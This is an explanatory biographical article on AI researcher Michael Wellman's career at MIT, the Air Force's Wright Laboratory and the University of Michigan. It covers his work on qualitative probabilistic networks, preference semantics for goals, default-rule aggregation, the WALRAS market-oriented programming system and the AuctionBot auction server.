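# Michael Wellman: His Career and His Research, from Decision Theory to Strategic Agents

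## Who is Michael Wellman, and what posts and honours has he held?

Michael P. Wellman is an American computer scientist who joined the University of Michigan in 1992 and still works there. His field is artificial intelligence, and most of his research concerns programs that make decisions among other decision-makers, such as bidders in an online auction or traders on a stock exchange. He has directed Michigan's AI laboratory, edited one of the field's main journals and chaired a professional group, and he headed the university's computer science division from 2020 to 2024.

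In Michael Wellman's field, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue its own aims, whether a program, a person or a firm. Wellman began by studying how a single agent should choose when it can't be sure what will happen. He then moved on to agents whose results depend on what other agents do, which is a different kind of problem, and that difference is central to much of his career.

Suppose a delivery firm has to send a van across town. The main road usually takes 40 minutes, but one day in five an accident blocks it and the trip takes 120. The back road always takes 60. If the firm cares only about time, it can multiply the length of each possible trip by its probability and add up the results. The main road averages 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 120 = 56 minutes, four less than the back road.

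Time may not be all the firm cares about, though. If the van carries fish that spoils after 90 minutes, the firm might reckon a blocked trip as bad as losing 200 minutes. The main road's average is then 72, and the firm should take the back road. Decision theorists therefore put a number on how much the agent values each outcome, which they call its utility, and average that instead of minutes. The expected utility of an action *a* is

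EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. The rule is to take the action with the highest total.

This version of the example leaves out the accidents and the fish, and adds a second firm's van on the same streets. The main road takes 40 minutes if one van uses it, but 70 for each if both do. The back road still takes 60. If the first firm thinks its rival will take the main road with probability *p*, its own average time there is 40 + 30*p* minutes, which is shorter than the back road's 60 as long as *p* is below two thirds.

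This resembles the accident problem, except that the rival calculates. Its choice depends on what it expects the first firm to do, and the first firm's choice depends on what it expects of the rival. If each puts *p* at one half, both take the main road and arrive ten minutes later than they would have by the back road. This is a small multi-agent system, a setting in which several agents act and each one's results depend on what the others do. Each firm can still use expected utility to choose once it has a value for *p*, but expected utility doesn't supply that value.

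One response is to change the rules, for example by selling the right to use the main road to whichever firm will pay more. Another is to treat the situation as a game and look for pairs of choices where neither firm would want to change its own choice. Wellman has worked on both approaches. When Michigan gave him a named professorship in 2015, his dean described the broad theme of his work as "the interplay of technology and incentives in shaping behavior".

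### Degrees and posts

The best source for the dates of Wellman's career is the records of the University of Michigan's Board of Regents, its elected governing body. The Regents approve senior appointments, and the requests they receive include a short biography of the candidate. Wellman's biography in the November 2015 issue of the university's *Summary of Personnel Actions* covers his degrees and academic ranks, and the October 2020 and September 2025 issues add his administrative jobs. Deans write these biographies to support an appointment, so one should discount the praise, but there is little reason to doubt the dates, which agree from one version to the next.

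| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1983, 1985 | Bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science, MIT |
| 1988 | Ph.D. in artificial intelligence, MIT |
| 1988–1992 | Research scientist, US Air Force Wright Laboratory; during this time also adjunct assistant professor, Air Force Institute of Technology |
| 1992 | Assistant professor, University of Michigan |
| 1996 | Associate professor, with tenure |
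| 1998–2000 | Chief market technologist, TradingDynamics, Inc. |
| 2001 | Professor |
| 2001–2005 | Director, Artificial Intelligence Laboratory |
| 2007–2009 | Associate chair, Computer Science and Engineering |
| 2013–2016 | Member, College of Engineering Executive Committee |
| 2015–present | Lynn A. Conway Collegiate Professor of Computer Science and Engineering |
| 2016–2020 | Associate dean for academic affairs, College of Engineering |
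| 2020–2024 | Richard H. Orenstein Division Chair of Computer Science and Engineering |

Wellman earned all three of his degrees at one university and has spent his whole professorial career at another. In between, he worked for four years at an Air Force laboratory in Ohio, his only full-time research job outside a university. During that time he also held a teaching title at the Air Force's graduate school.

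TradingDynamics was a start-up that commercialised Wellman's work on internet auctions. He worked there for two years, between his promotions of 1996 and 2001, while keeping his professorship at Michigan. The university's account shows no break in his appointment.

The table also shows that from 2013 to 2024 he always had some part in running the engineering college, first on its executive committee, then as associate dean, then as head of a division. He received his most recent research award during those years, in 2014, so he had not given up research for administration.

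### The Lynn A. Conway professorship

Lynn Conway, who died in 2024, was a computer engineer and a member of Michigan's engineering faculty from 1985. She is best known for her work in the 1970s with Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology. They reduced the design of very dense microchips to simple rules that students could learn and apply without working for a chip manufacturer. Their textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, brought the method into university courses. The professorship honours her as a former colleague and doesn't require its holder to work in her field, which is far from Wellman's.

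The Regents created the professorship in October 2015. A month later the dean of engineering and the college's executive committee recommended Wellman for it, and the Regents approved the appointment on 19 November, effective 1 November. Some biographies give the year as 2016, probably because the college did not announce the appointment until May of that year.

The title runs for five years at a time, and the College of Engineering pays for it from its own funds. The Regents renewed Wellman's appointment in October 2020, to the end of October 2025, and again on 18 September 2025, to 31 October 2030. They had created the post a month before giving it to him, and his terms have been continuous, so he must be the only person who has held it.

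He holds tenure under a second title, professor of electrical engineering and computer science, which has no end date. The University of Michigan gave him only these two current titles in the 2025 renewal.

### Running the laboratory, the college and the division

Wellman directed the AI Laboratory from 2001, the year he was promoted to full professor, until 2005. The laboratory dates from 1988 and brings together Michigan's researchers in artificial intelligence. In 2007 he became associate chair of Computer Science and Engineering, a post he held for two years.

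Wellman's role as associate dean, which he took up in 2016, covered the whole college. According to the University of Michigan's *Wellman named chair of CSE* (2020), he became a leader in the college's diversity, equity and inclusion efforts during those years and co-chaired its ME2020 Values & Culture Initiative.

In August 2020 he returned to his own subject as division chair, succeeding Peter Chen, who had been interim chair since February. The post is a little more senior than "division" suggests. Electrical Engineering and Computer Science is formally a single department, but its two halves have separate chairs, and the college's organisation chart lists those chairs alongside the heads of whole departments such as Aerospace Engineering.

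The September issue of the University of Michigan's *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2020) lists Wellman's term as chair as 31 August 2020 to 31 May 2023. The Regents did not vote until 17 September, but an interim approval let him start on time. The university's *New associate deans of academic affairs and research named* (2020) identifies Steve Ceccio as Wellman's successor in the associate deanship. Ceccio also started on 31 August, so Wellman held the two posts consecutively.

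It is less clear when he stepped down as chair. He must have stayed beyond his first term, because the University of Michigan later gave his years in the post as 2020 to 2024. Some accounts say he left in June 2024, but the university's August 2024 chart, *Academic Affairs, College of Engineering* (2024), still lists "M. Wellman" as head of the division. The February 2025 edition, *Academic Affairs, College of Engineering* (2025), lists A. Prakash instead. If the charts and the Regents' dates are accurate, the change happened between August and December 2024. A June handover is possible only if the August chart was already out of date when the university issued it, as organisation charts sometimes are.

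### Two fellowships and a research award

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American scholarly society in the field, elected Wellman a fellow in 2001, 13 years after his doctorate. AAAI reserves the title for people who have contributed to the field over a long period, usually at least ten years. It cited his work on decision theory, planning, and reasoning about probability and utility without exact numbers, all of which concern how one agent should think. It also cited his work on multi-agent systems, computational economics and electronic commerce, and his work as a journal editor.

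Four years later the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest general computing society, made him a fellow on narrower grounds, for his work on market-based and decentralised computation. In decentralised computation, no single program holds all the information or controls all the others. In the market-based kind, the separate programs coordinate through prices.

The two fellowships are useful evidence about Wellman's reputation because the reasons for them differ so much. In 2001 the AAAI still honoured the work on single decision-makers that he had done at MIT and in the Air Force laboratory. The ACM's reasons in 2005 did not mention that work. The University of Michigan's research summary of November 2015 also omits it and begins with "early investigations in computational markets". A reader who knew only that summary would think Wellman had specialised in markets from the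 start.

His third major honour was the 2014 Autonomous Agents Research Award from SIGAI, the ACM's special interest group on artificial intelligence. The award goes each year to a researcher whose current work has an important influence on the study of agents. The selection committee credited him with pioneering work that helped bring economic ideas into research on multi-agent systems (ACM SIGAI, *Michael Wellman (2014 Autonomous Agents Research Award)*, 2024).

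It also cited his contributions to computational game theory, which develops algorithms for analysing strategic situations, and to mechanism design, the study of how to write the rules of an auction or market so that self-interested participants still produce a good result overall. In the two-van example, mechanism design would mean working out how to sell the main road so that neither firm gains by lying about how much it values speed.

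The committee's other, more practical reason was Wellman's "instrumental role" in launching the Trading Agent Competition, an annual contest between trading programs from different research groups. Such a contest gives researchers a common test, which they can use whether or not they accept its founder's theories. The citation is good evidence of how colleagues saw Wellman in 2014, but it names no individual papers, so it doesn't help much in identifying which results earned him that standing.

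The 2025 biography mentions no award after the one in 2014. This is only weak evidence that he has won none, since the 2015 and 2020 biographies, which his deans put together, left out even the 2014 award.

### SIGecom and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*

Wellman was also the first elected chair of SIGecom, another of the ACM's special interest groups. The group originally focused on electronic commerce and later changed its name to economics and computation. It brings together computer scientists and economists who work on auctions, online markets and the behaviour of self-interested agents. Its main activity is an annual research conference, and it also publishes a newsletter, *SIGecom Exchanges*.

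Wellman was the first leader elected by the group's members, though not necessarily its first leader. The ACM normally appoints a new group's first officers, and the members elect their successors once the group is established. His election was a sign that a community that included economists had accepted someone who came to markets from artificial intelligence.

His other major service to the profession was as executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The journal started in 1993 and was one of the first scientific journals to publish on the internet, free to readers. It covers all of artificial intelligence, so the job required judgement well outside his own specialities.

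The University of Michigan listed both positions in 2015 without giving years, but the SIGecom chairmanship had ended by then. His editorial work had begun by 2001, when the AAAI cited it among its reasons for electing him a fellow. He was already helping to run one of the field's general journals around the time he finished at TradingDynamics and took over the AI Laboratory.

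## What did he work on at MIT and the Air Force laboratory?

For a planning program of the 1980s, a programmer described what each action did and stated a goal, such as "the patient is cured", and the planner searched for a sequence of actions that was certain to achieve it. The planner had no way to choose between sequences when none was certain to work, or when several were. And because a goal is either reached or not, it couldn't express even a simple preference, such as for a longer life over a shorter one.

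Decision analysts, who advise doctors and companies on risky choices, could handle all of this with expected utility, but only after somebody had thought of a handful of sensible plans and supplied exact probabilities and utilities for the outcomes. A computer that builds plans by combining actions produces a vast number of them, most of them silly. The numbers also may not apply elsewhere, since a model of disease that fits one hospital's patients may not fit another's.

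Wellman spent his doctoral years on the gap between these two methods. The general project is called decision-theoretic planning, which means choosing a course of action by comparing expected utilities instead of only checking whether a goal is reached. His thesis, *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty* (1988), addressed one part of it, which he called tradeoff formulation. Before comparing plans, a program should discard those that no sensible person would consider, such as operating only if a test shows that surgery won't work. The remaining plans involve real tradeoffs, and the program needs more exact knowledge only to choose among them.

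Peter Szolovits supervised Wellman, who belonged to MIT's Clinical Decision Making Group. Wellman worked with physicians at the New England Medical Center, whose case files supplied the thesis's main example. Medicine suited the thesis's subject because doctors often know the direction of a treatment's effect but not its size.

### Signs instead of numbers

Wellman recorded that kind of knowledge in a qualitative probabilistic network, a graph of uncertain quantities whose links say only whether one makes another more or less likely. Suppose *a* and *b* are both yes-or-no matters, such as "the patient takes the drug" and "the patient recovers". Then *a* positively influences *b* if

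Pr(*b* | *a*, *x*) ≥ Pr(*b* | not *a*, *x*)

for every setting *x* of *b*'s other direct causes. A negative influence reverses the inequality.

This condition is demanding because it must hold for every setting. A drug that helps most patients but harms the elderly doesn't get a plus sign, even if its average result is good. But when a relationship does have a sign, a program can apply it to any patient. Coronary disease, for instance, reduces a person's capacity for exercise at any age, whether or not they smoke, though the size of the reduction depends on both age and smoking.

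Many quantities have more than two values, so Wellman needed a general version. Write F(*z* | *a*, *x*) for the probability that *b* is no higher than *z*. Then *a* positively influences *b* if, whenever *a*₁ ≥ *a*₂,

F(*z* | *a*₁, *x*) ≤ F(*z* | *a*₂, *x*) for every *z* and *x*.

In words, raising *a* never makes *b* less likely to exceed any given level. Economists and statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. A comparison of averages would be simpler, but unlike dominance, it can change direction when one switches from an ordinary scale to a logarithmic one.

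The signs become useful when a program combines them. If *a* affects *c* only through *b*, and all three are yes-or-no matters, then with the other causes held fixed

Pr(*c* | *a*) − Pr(*c* | not *a*) = [Pr(*b* | *a*) − Pr(*b* | not *a*)] × [Pr(*c* | *b*) − Pr(*c* | not *b*)].

The effect along the path is the product of the effects on its two links, so its sign is the product of their signs. When two paths connect the same pair of quantities, the program adds their signs. A zero means no influence, and a question mark means the direction is unknown.

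| Signs to combine | Along one path (multiply) | Across two paths (add) |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| − and − | + | − |
| + and − | − | ? |
| + and 0 | 0 | + |
| − and 0 | 0 | − |
| ? and + or − | ? | ? |
| ? and 0 | 0 | ? |

### What the signs can settle

For example, a treatment may control a disease but have side effects. Treatment makes control more likely and control improves health, so that path gives + × + = +. Treatment also makes side effects more likely, and they harm health, so that path gives + × − = −. The two paths sum to "?", which means the signs alone don't determine whether the treatment improves health overall.

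That answer is correct, because the signs are consistent with the treatment being worthwhile or not. Suppose the treatment raises the chance of control by 0.4 and the chance of side effects by 0.3. If control adds 10 units of health, the expected gain is 4. The treatment is worthwhile if side effects reduce health by 5 units, for an expected loss of 1.5, but not if they reduce it by 20, for an expected loss of 6.

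The method does better when there is a test for the disease. Wellman worked through this case in a paper from his MIT years, *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (online since 2013). The test carries some risk, and a positive result makes the disease more likely. A doctor can test or not, and can then treat always, never, only after a positive result or only after a negative one. The signs alone rule out all but three of these eight strategies: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat only after a positive result.

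Two of the other five make no sense, because they depend on the result of a test that the doctor didn't perform. In two more, the doctor runs the test but ignores the result, so the patient bears the test's risk without any benefit. The last one, testing and then treating only patients who test negative, is harder to rule out, because it can be better than treating only those who test positive if the test misses most cases and the treatment is mild.

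Wellman compared the perverse strategy of treating only patients who test negative with skipping the test and treating patients at random, with a probability equal to the test's chance of missing a real case. Under random treatment, sick patients are treated as often as under the perverse strategy, healthy patients are treated no more often, and nobody runs the risk of the test. A random choice between treating and not treating can't beat the better of the two, so treating only the negatives can never be best. The proof uses no figures for how common the disease is, how accurate the test is or how bad the side effects are.

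In the thesis, Wellman added a second kind of sign, which describes how two causes interact. Two causes have positive synergy if raising one increases the effect of raising the other. Synergy let him draw useful conclusions even about plans that involve a tradeoff, and it gave his program its name, SUDO-PLANNER, for "Synergy-driven, Utilitarian, Dominance-Oriented Planner".

The program's test case was a patient with a large aneurysm, a swelling in the main artery of the abdomen that could fatally burst. Surgeons could repair it, but diseased arteries to the patient's heart and brain made a heart attack or stroke during surgery more likely. SUDO-PLANNER built a small network, looked for plans it could discard, then added more detail and repeated the process. It couldn't determine whether to operate, but it established that repair does more good the larger the aneurysm, so the best policy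 must be to operate above some threshold size. That rules out any plan to repair a small aneurysm but leave a larger one alone in an otherwise identical patient.

The heart disease was harder to handle. It makes the operation more dangerous, which counts against surgery. But it also shortens the patient's life expectancy, which counts slightly in favour because the patient has less to lose from the operation's other risks. Wellman had no doubt that the danger mattered more, but a network of signs records only the direction of each effect, not its size. He therefore supplied the answer by hand, and the program needed five such answers to finish the case.

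This was the only case that SUDO-PLANNER worked through completely, and small changes to its medical knowledge could make it go wrong. Wellman acknowledged this, calling the program's outlook "quite dim" and defending the approach instead. The fair conclusion is that the thesis gave a sound theory of what signs imply and showed that a program could use it, but gave no evidence that such a program would help doctors.

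### How one question mark spreads

The table of signs shows why the method works poorly on large networks. A question mark remains a question mark when anything is added to it or when it is multiplied by a plus or a minus. Only multiplying by zero removes it. In a large network, many paths may connect two quantities, and a single pair of paths with opposite signs is enough to make the answer a question mark.

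In *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (1998), Liu and Wellman used flu shots as an example. A shot makes flu less likely and pain more likely. Flu and pain both reduce well-being, so the shot's overall effect is ambiguous, which is represented by a question mark. If that effect influences whether to see a doctor, that decision gets a question mark too, whatever else the network contains.

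Wellman (1990) made one early repair himself, in *Exploiting Functional Dependencies in Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*. Some quantities depend exactly on others, as a total depends on its parts. The paper showed that a program can avoid some question marks by treating these exact links separately from uncertain ones.

His work with Max Henrion, a specialist in decision analysis, also extended what could be determined from signs. Suppose a burglar alarm rings and the radio then reports an earthquake, which could have set it off too. A burglary now seems less likely. Researchers call this "explaining away", and it is hard to handle with a system of signs because neither cause influences the other. They become connected only when someone learns that the alarm rang.

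Wellman and Henrion (1991), in *Qualitative Intercausal Relations, or Explaining Explaining Away*, and again in their journal article *Explaining 'explaining away'* (1993), analysed when this happens and when the reverse does. The deciding property is one they called product synergy. For two yes-or-no causes *a* and *b* that are independent beforehand, and an effect *c* that has occurred, one cause explains away the other if

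Pr(*c* | *a*, *b*) × Pr(*c* | neither) < Pr(*c* | *a* only) × Pr(*c* | *b* only).

If the alarm rings with probability 0.95 when both causes are present, 0.9 for a burglary alone, 0.3 for an earthquake alone and 0.001 for neither, the left side is 0.00095 and the right side is 0.27. Once the alarm has rung, learning of an earthquake therefore makes a burglary much less likely. The opposite happens with a safe that usually opens only when two employees both use their keys. If the safe is found open, evidence that one employee used a key is also evidence that the other did.

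In *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, Druzdzel and Henrion (1993) then found a fast way to pass signs through a network without dismantling it. Their method shows how an observation affects every quantity at once. This made the reasoning easier to explain to users but didn't remove the ambiguity.

Liu and Wellman tackled the ambiguity by bringing numbers back a little at a time. Their algorithm tries the signs first. If it gets a question mark, it uses exact probabilities to eliminate one quantity from the network, works out the new signs and tries again. They tested it on random networks of ten quantities, 10,000 at each setting, leaving out those where the true answer was ambiguous. In sparse networks it got an answer after about 70 to 73 per cent of the eliminations a full calculation would need, and in dense ones after about 85 per cent.

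These are modest savings, and the algorithm needs a complete numerical model to fall back on. Much of the appeal of signs was that nobody had to collect the numbers. Liu and Wellman saw that someone who has collected them anyway may as well use them for everything, and they thought this was perhaps the main reason qualitative methods had seen so little practical use.

Much later, Carter (2022) described a different problem with Wellman's rules in *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks*. The rules let a program reverse a link and keep its sign, so that if a high temperature makes a high reading more likely, a high reading makes a high temperature more likely. This inference is valid for yes-or-no quantities but can fail for others.

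Carter's counterexample is a temperature probe on a scale from 0 to 10. The probe is normally exact, but it occasionally fails and gives a random reading between 5 and 10. If it reads 4.5, the temperature is certainly 4.5. If it reads 6, the temperature is probably 6, but there is a small chance that it is below 4. The higher reading makes a temperature below 4 more likely, so the reversed link should not have a plus sign. According to Carter, Wellman had treated his definition as interchangeable with a stronger one that works in both directions, and later researchers built the mistake into their algorithms.

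The error is most serious for diagnosis, which involves reasoning from effects back to causes. It is much less serious for Wellman's planning work, because the test-and-treat example uses only yes-or-no quantities and the part of SUDO-PLANNER that discarded plans never reversed a link.

### Research at Wright Laboratory

Wellman belonged to the AI Office at Wright Laboratory. The evidence for his research there consists of publications and the affiliations printed on them, which don't show what duties the Air Force gave him.

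He published much of his thesis work during these years. *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990), the main journal account of the networks, appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*. *Graphical inference in qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990) presented the methods of inference in the journal *Networks*. Morgan Kaufmann published the thesis as a book (1990). The paper on functional dependencies and his first paper with Henrion also date from this period.

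In the autumn of 1990 he joined Thomas Dean of Brown University, who was turning his lecture notes on robot problem-solving into a textbook. The text appears in *Planning and Control*, Brown's final report on a Defense Department research contract, which lists Wellman's affiliation as "USAF Wright Laboratory". Dean and Wellman wanted to connect planning with control theory, the engineering study of how to steer a physical process. One of their first examples is a tank of fluid with a valve on the inlet pipe. To keep the fluid at three metres, a controller can measure the level constantly or use an equation to predict it, and each option requires sensors or computing time.

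The book was partly a response to a 1980s fashion for robots that reacted to their surroundings without planning ahead. It treated reacting and planning as two ways of controlling a process, which an engineer could compare using the same mathematics. The book called itself a "tentative first step".

### What does it mean to have a goal?

Wellman's thesis had criticized goals as a basis for planning, but goals are convenient, and nearly every planner used them. He and Jon Doyle of MIT asked what a goal must mean for a planner to be rational in pursuing it. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) gives the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The goal can't mean that the monkey prefers every outcome with bananas to every outcome without them, because it might get the bananas only after hours of effort, or get them and slip on a peel.

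They proposed that a goal is a preference with all else equal. Let *r* describe everything about an outcome except whether *g* is true. Then *g* is a goal if, for every *r*, the agent finds "*g* and *r*" at least as desirable as "not *g* and *r*". This definition has the same form as the definition of a positive influence, with "at least as desirable" in place of "at least as likely".

It also shows how easily one can misstate a goal. A person prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise, so neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal. "Either I am not in the rain or I have my coat on" is one, and so, more simply, is being dry. Whether something counts as a goal depends partly on how one divides up the description of the world, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to give a planner only a list of goals.

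Some standard planning methods also fail the test. Planners often split a goal into parts and pursue each separately. But a hiker who wants a tent and its poles may prefer carrying neither to carrying the poles alone, so "have the poles" isn't a goal even though "have the tent and the poles" is. Wellman and Doyle also pointed out that reaching a genuine goal can leave the agent worse off, because the actions that achieve it may change other things. A designer can therefore use their definition to decide when goals are a safe shortcut, but not to choose between conflicting goals. They continued to develop the idea in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (1994), after Wellman had moved to Michigan.

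### The limits of combining default rules

Doyle and Wellman's other main result concerned default rules, which a program uses to make assumptions until it learns otherwise. These rules often conflict. In a standard example, Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans are typically not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Researchers had proposed several principles for settling such conflicts, such as trusting the more specific rule or the better statistics, and many hoped to combine them into one universal theory.

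Doyle had already cast doubt on this hope in *On Universal Theories of Defaults* (1988). He and Wellman circulated a joint version as an MIT memo in October 1989 and published the full argument as *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories* (1991). They treated each principle as a voter that ranks the possible sets of beliefs, so the search for a universal theory became a search for a fair voting system.

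Economists already knew of a difficulty with such a search. Suppose one principle ranks three sets of beliefs in the order A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. By majority vote A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no best set. Kenneth Arrow had proved in the 1950s that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no voting system can guarantee a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and compare any two options without regard to the others, unless one voter always prevails.

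Doyle and Wellman adapted the proof to default rules, showing that any automatic way of combining the principles will sometimes lead to irrational conclusions unless one principle is a complete theory by itself. People could instead settle every possible conflict in advance, but Doyle and Wellman judged that there were too many. They also did not expect much improvement on a fixed order of priority, in which the second principle matters only where the first is indifferent.

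The theorem rules out a guarantee for all cases, but a program could still work in a narrow field if its designers can work through the conflicts beforehand. Refusing to decide is not a general solution. Doyle and Wellman imagined a hungry donkey that prefers apples to hay but also prefers nearby food to distant food. If the hay is close and the apples are far away, a donkey that suspends judgement whenever its preferences conflict will starve.

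## How did he move from one decision-maker to markets of agents?

Wellman had already borrowed from economics when he and Doyle used Arrow's voting theorem to study default rules. Wellman (1992) borrowed much more, describing a group of planning programs that traded with one another to settle their competing claims on resources. His address on the conference paper is Wright Laboratory, so he began working on markets before he moved to Michigan.

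The fuller version, *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993), appeared in the first year of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. It starts from the problem of coordinating programs whose plans compete for the same trucks or fuel. An organisation may have to divide a planning job among such programs because they are in different places, have different information or are controlled by different people. A central planner could resolve these conflicts, but only by collecting the information and authority that the organisation had good reason to leave scattered.

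Wellman argued that coordinating programs was an economic problem. Each program acts on its own knowledge and in its own interest, and economists had spent a century studying how prices coordinate people who do the same. Coordinating through prices requires very little communication, since a program that knows the price of fuel doesn't have to know who else wants it or why. Economists had also worked out when prices lead to an efficient result, and a designer could use their theorems directly.

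He called the approach market-oriented programming. It solves a distributed allocation problem by setting up a simulated market and computing its equilibrium. Other researchers had built market-like systems since the early 1980s, but Wellman's followed the economists' theory of interconnected markets closely enough for the theory's results to apply, and it was a general tool that programmers could use for many problems.

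### Competitive equilibrium and WALRAS

The equilibrium in question is a competitive equilibrium: prices and trades at which supply equals demand when every agent takes prices as given. Suppose agent *i* starts with a bundle of goods **e**ᵢ and the prices are **p**. If it is a consumer, it picks the bundle **x**ᵢ that maximises

*u*ᵢ(**x**ᵢ) subject to **p** · **x**ᵢ ≤ **p** · **e**ᵢ,

so it gets the most utility it can afford by selling what it owns. A producer, which turns some goods into others, maximises profit instead. The prices are an equilibrium if, when all the agents do this, the total amount of each good that they want equals the amount available. Under standard assumptions such an equilibrium exists, and no agent could then do better without another doing worse.

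Suppose agent A owns 8 units of good *x*, agent B owns 4 units of good *y*, and each spends half its wealth on each good. If the price of *y* is 1 and the price of *x* is *p*, A's wealth is 8*p*, so it spends 4*p* on *x* and keeps 4 units. B's wealth is 4, so it spends 2 on *x* and gets 2/*p* units. Total demand for *x* is 4 + 2/*p*, which equals the supply of 8 when *p* = 0.5. Each agent then ends up with 4 units of *x* and 2 of *y*, so the market for *y* clears too.

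Wellman's program for finding such prices was WALRAS, which he named after Léon Walras, the nineteenth-century French economist who first described markets in this way. WALRAS runs a separate auction for each good. To bid on a good, an agent assumes that all other prices will stay fixed, works out how much of the good it would buy or sell at every possible price, and sends that curve to the good's auction. The auction adds up the curves, finds the price at which purchases equal sales, and posts it. The new price may make agents' bids for other goods out of date, so they send new ones. The process stops when every market clears and no agent has a bid to revise.

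In the example, both prices start at 1. The auction for *x* receives the two curves and lowers the price to 0.5. A's goods are now worth 4 instead of 8, so it revises its bid for *y* and plans to spend 2. B keeps 2 of its own 4 units at any price. The auction for *y* therefore clears at its existing price of 1, and WALRAS can stop.

The order of bidding matters. If both auctions had recomputed their prices at the same time, *x* would have fallen to 0.5 while *y* rose to 2. The next round would have returned both to 1, and the cycle would have repeated for ever. Wellman saw such oscillations when he synchronised WALRAS, so he had the program call on agents in random order.

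Even then, whether the procedure reaches an equilibrium depends on the goods. In *The WALRAS Algorithm*, Cheng and Wellman (1998) proved that it does if the goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in one good's price never reduces the demand for another. Tea and coffee usually satisfy this condition, but a flight and a hotel room at the destination don't, because a traveller who can't afford the room won't want the flight.

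### The transport experiment

Wellman tested WALRAS on a small network with four places. One shipper had to move 10 units of cargo from place 1 to place 4, and another had to move 10 from 4 to 1. Both had to pass through place 2. From there each could take a direct road to its destination or a detour through place 3, and the two detours shared the road from 2 to 3. Traffic made every road more expensive. Moving *x* units cost 2*x*² + 5*x* on roads to or from place 3 and *x*² + 20*x* on the others.

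At first the shippers split each road's cost in proportion to their use. Each sent 2.86 units by the shared detour, for a total cost of 1,143. The best plan costs 1,136 and has each shipper send only about 2.14 units that way. The shippers overused the detour because they paid its average cost, about 16 per unit, while each further unit added about 28 to the total. The other shipper bore part of the difference.

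Wellman then added carriers, one for each road, which sold transport to the shippers for profit. If the price of using the road from 1 to 2 is *p* and transport resources cost 1, that road's carrier earns *py* − (*y*² + 20*y*) from moving *y* units. Its profit is greatest when *y* = (*p* − 20)/2, where the price equals the cost of moving one more unit. Shippers now faced the full cost of their choices, and WALRAS found the cheapest plan.

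| | Shippers split the costs | Carriers added |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of transport | 1,143 | 1,136 |
| Shippers' payments | 1,143 | 1,514 |
| Carriers' profits | 0 | 378 |
| Price per unit on the shared road | 16.3 | 22.1 |

The shippers paid more, but Wellman divided the carriers' profits equally between the two shippers, which left both slightly better off than before. The cargo flows were within 10 per cent of the right answer after 36 rounds of bidding and within 1 per cent after 72.

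In a third version, he added middlemen who bought transport on connecting roads and resold it as a single journey. The shippers no longer needed to know the map, no agent dealt in more than three goods, and the result was still the cheapest plan.

A saving of 0.6 per cent on seven roads does little to justify replacing other methods. The third version also behaved almost exactly like an algorithm that Robert Gallager had published for communication networks in 1977. Wellman acknowledged that a specialised method might beat a market on any particular problem, and that the flexibility he hoped for was still speculation. The experiment is valuable mainly because changing who owned the roads changed the outcome just as economic theory predicts. A designer could therefore diagnose and repair a system that worked badly as an economist would.

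### When an agent can move the price

WALRAS agents ignore their own effect on prices, which is reasonable for a small trader in a large market. In the earlier example, however, A owns all of *x*. B spends 2 units of *y* on *x* whatever the price, so A receives that amount however little it sells. At the equilibrium, A sells 4 units at 0.5 each. If it offers only 1, the price rises to 2, and A finishes with 7 units of *x* instead of 4 and the same amount of *y*. B gets 1 unit of *x* instead of 4. Both could then gain from trading a little more, but A would lose by putting more on the market, because that would lower the price of everything it sells.

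In a simulated market, the programmer can prevent this by writing agents that take prices as given. Wellman also suggested splitting large agents into smaller ones, letting new agents enter freely, and hiding the market's structure so that a powerful agent couldn't tell how to exploit it. The alternative was to drop the assumption that agents take prices as given and model their strategies with game theory. A programmer who doesn't control the agents has fewer options, since their owners will look for any profitable strategy.

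### AuctionBot and TradingDynamics

Wellman's next major system, the Michigan Internet AuctionBot, was open to other people's agents. He built it with his doctoral student Peter Wurman and with William Walsh, and it began running in September 1996. People could set up auctions and bid through web forms, and later their programs could do so over a direct network connection.

Most auction sites of the period offered one or two kinds of auction. Wurman, Walsh and Wellman (1998) explained in *Flexible double auctions for electronic commerce* that AuctionBot divided an auction into three jobs: accepting bids, announcing prices while bidding was open, and matching buyers with sellers. A user could choose separate rules for each job, and so assemble most of the kinds of auction economists had studied.

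The auction's designers couldn't make strangers bid honestly, so they worked out when honest bidding would be in a bidder's interest. Suppose one buyer would pay up to $10 for an item that its seller would give away for nothing. Any price from $0 to $10 balances supply and demand. If the auction always sets the price at the lowest of these, the buyer has no reason to bid less than $10, because the buyer's bid doesn't determine the price. But the seller can raise the price by asking for $9. If the auction always sets the highest price instead, the incentives are reversed.

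Wurman and colleagues proved that this holds in general when each person trades one unit. The auction can make honesty the best policy for buyers or for sellers, but not for both. The guarantee also fails for a buyer of several units, who may use the buyer's version of A's tactic and bid low on the last unit to reduce the price of the rest.

*An API for Internet Auctions* (1998), an article for programmers in Dr. Dobb's by two members of Michigan's staff, describes how people used AuctionBot. The service was free, and the university had used it to sell goods and run experiments. In one demonstration, software agents competed for a factory's spare production time. AuctionBot determined prices but didn't handle payments, and its designers had deliberately left out serious security. It was a research tool that the public could also use, and a large commercial exchange would have needed more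 than it offered.

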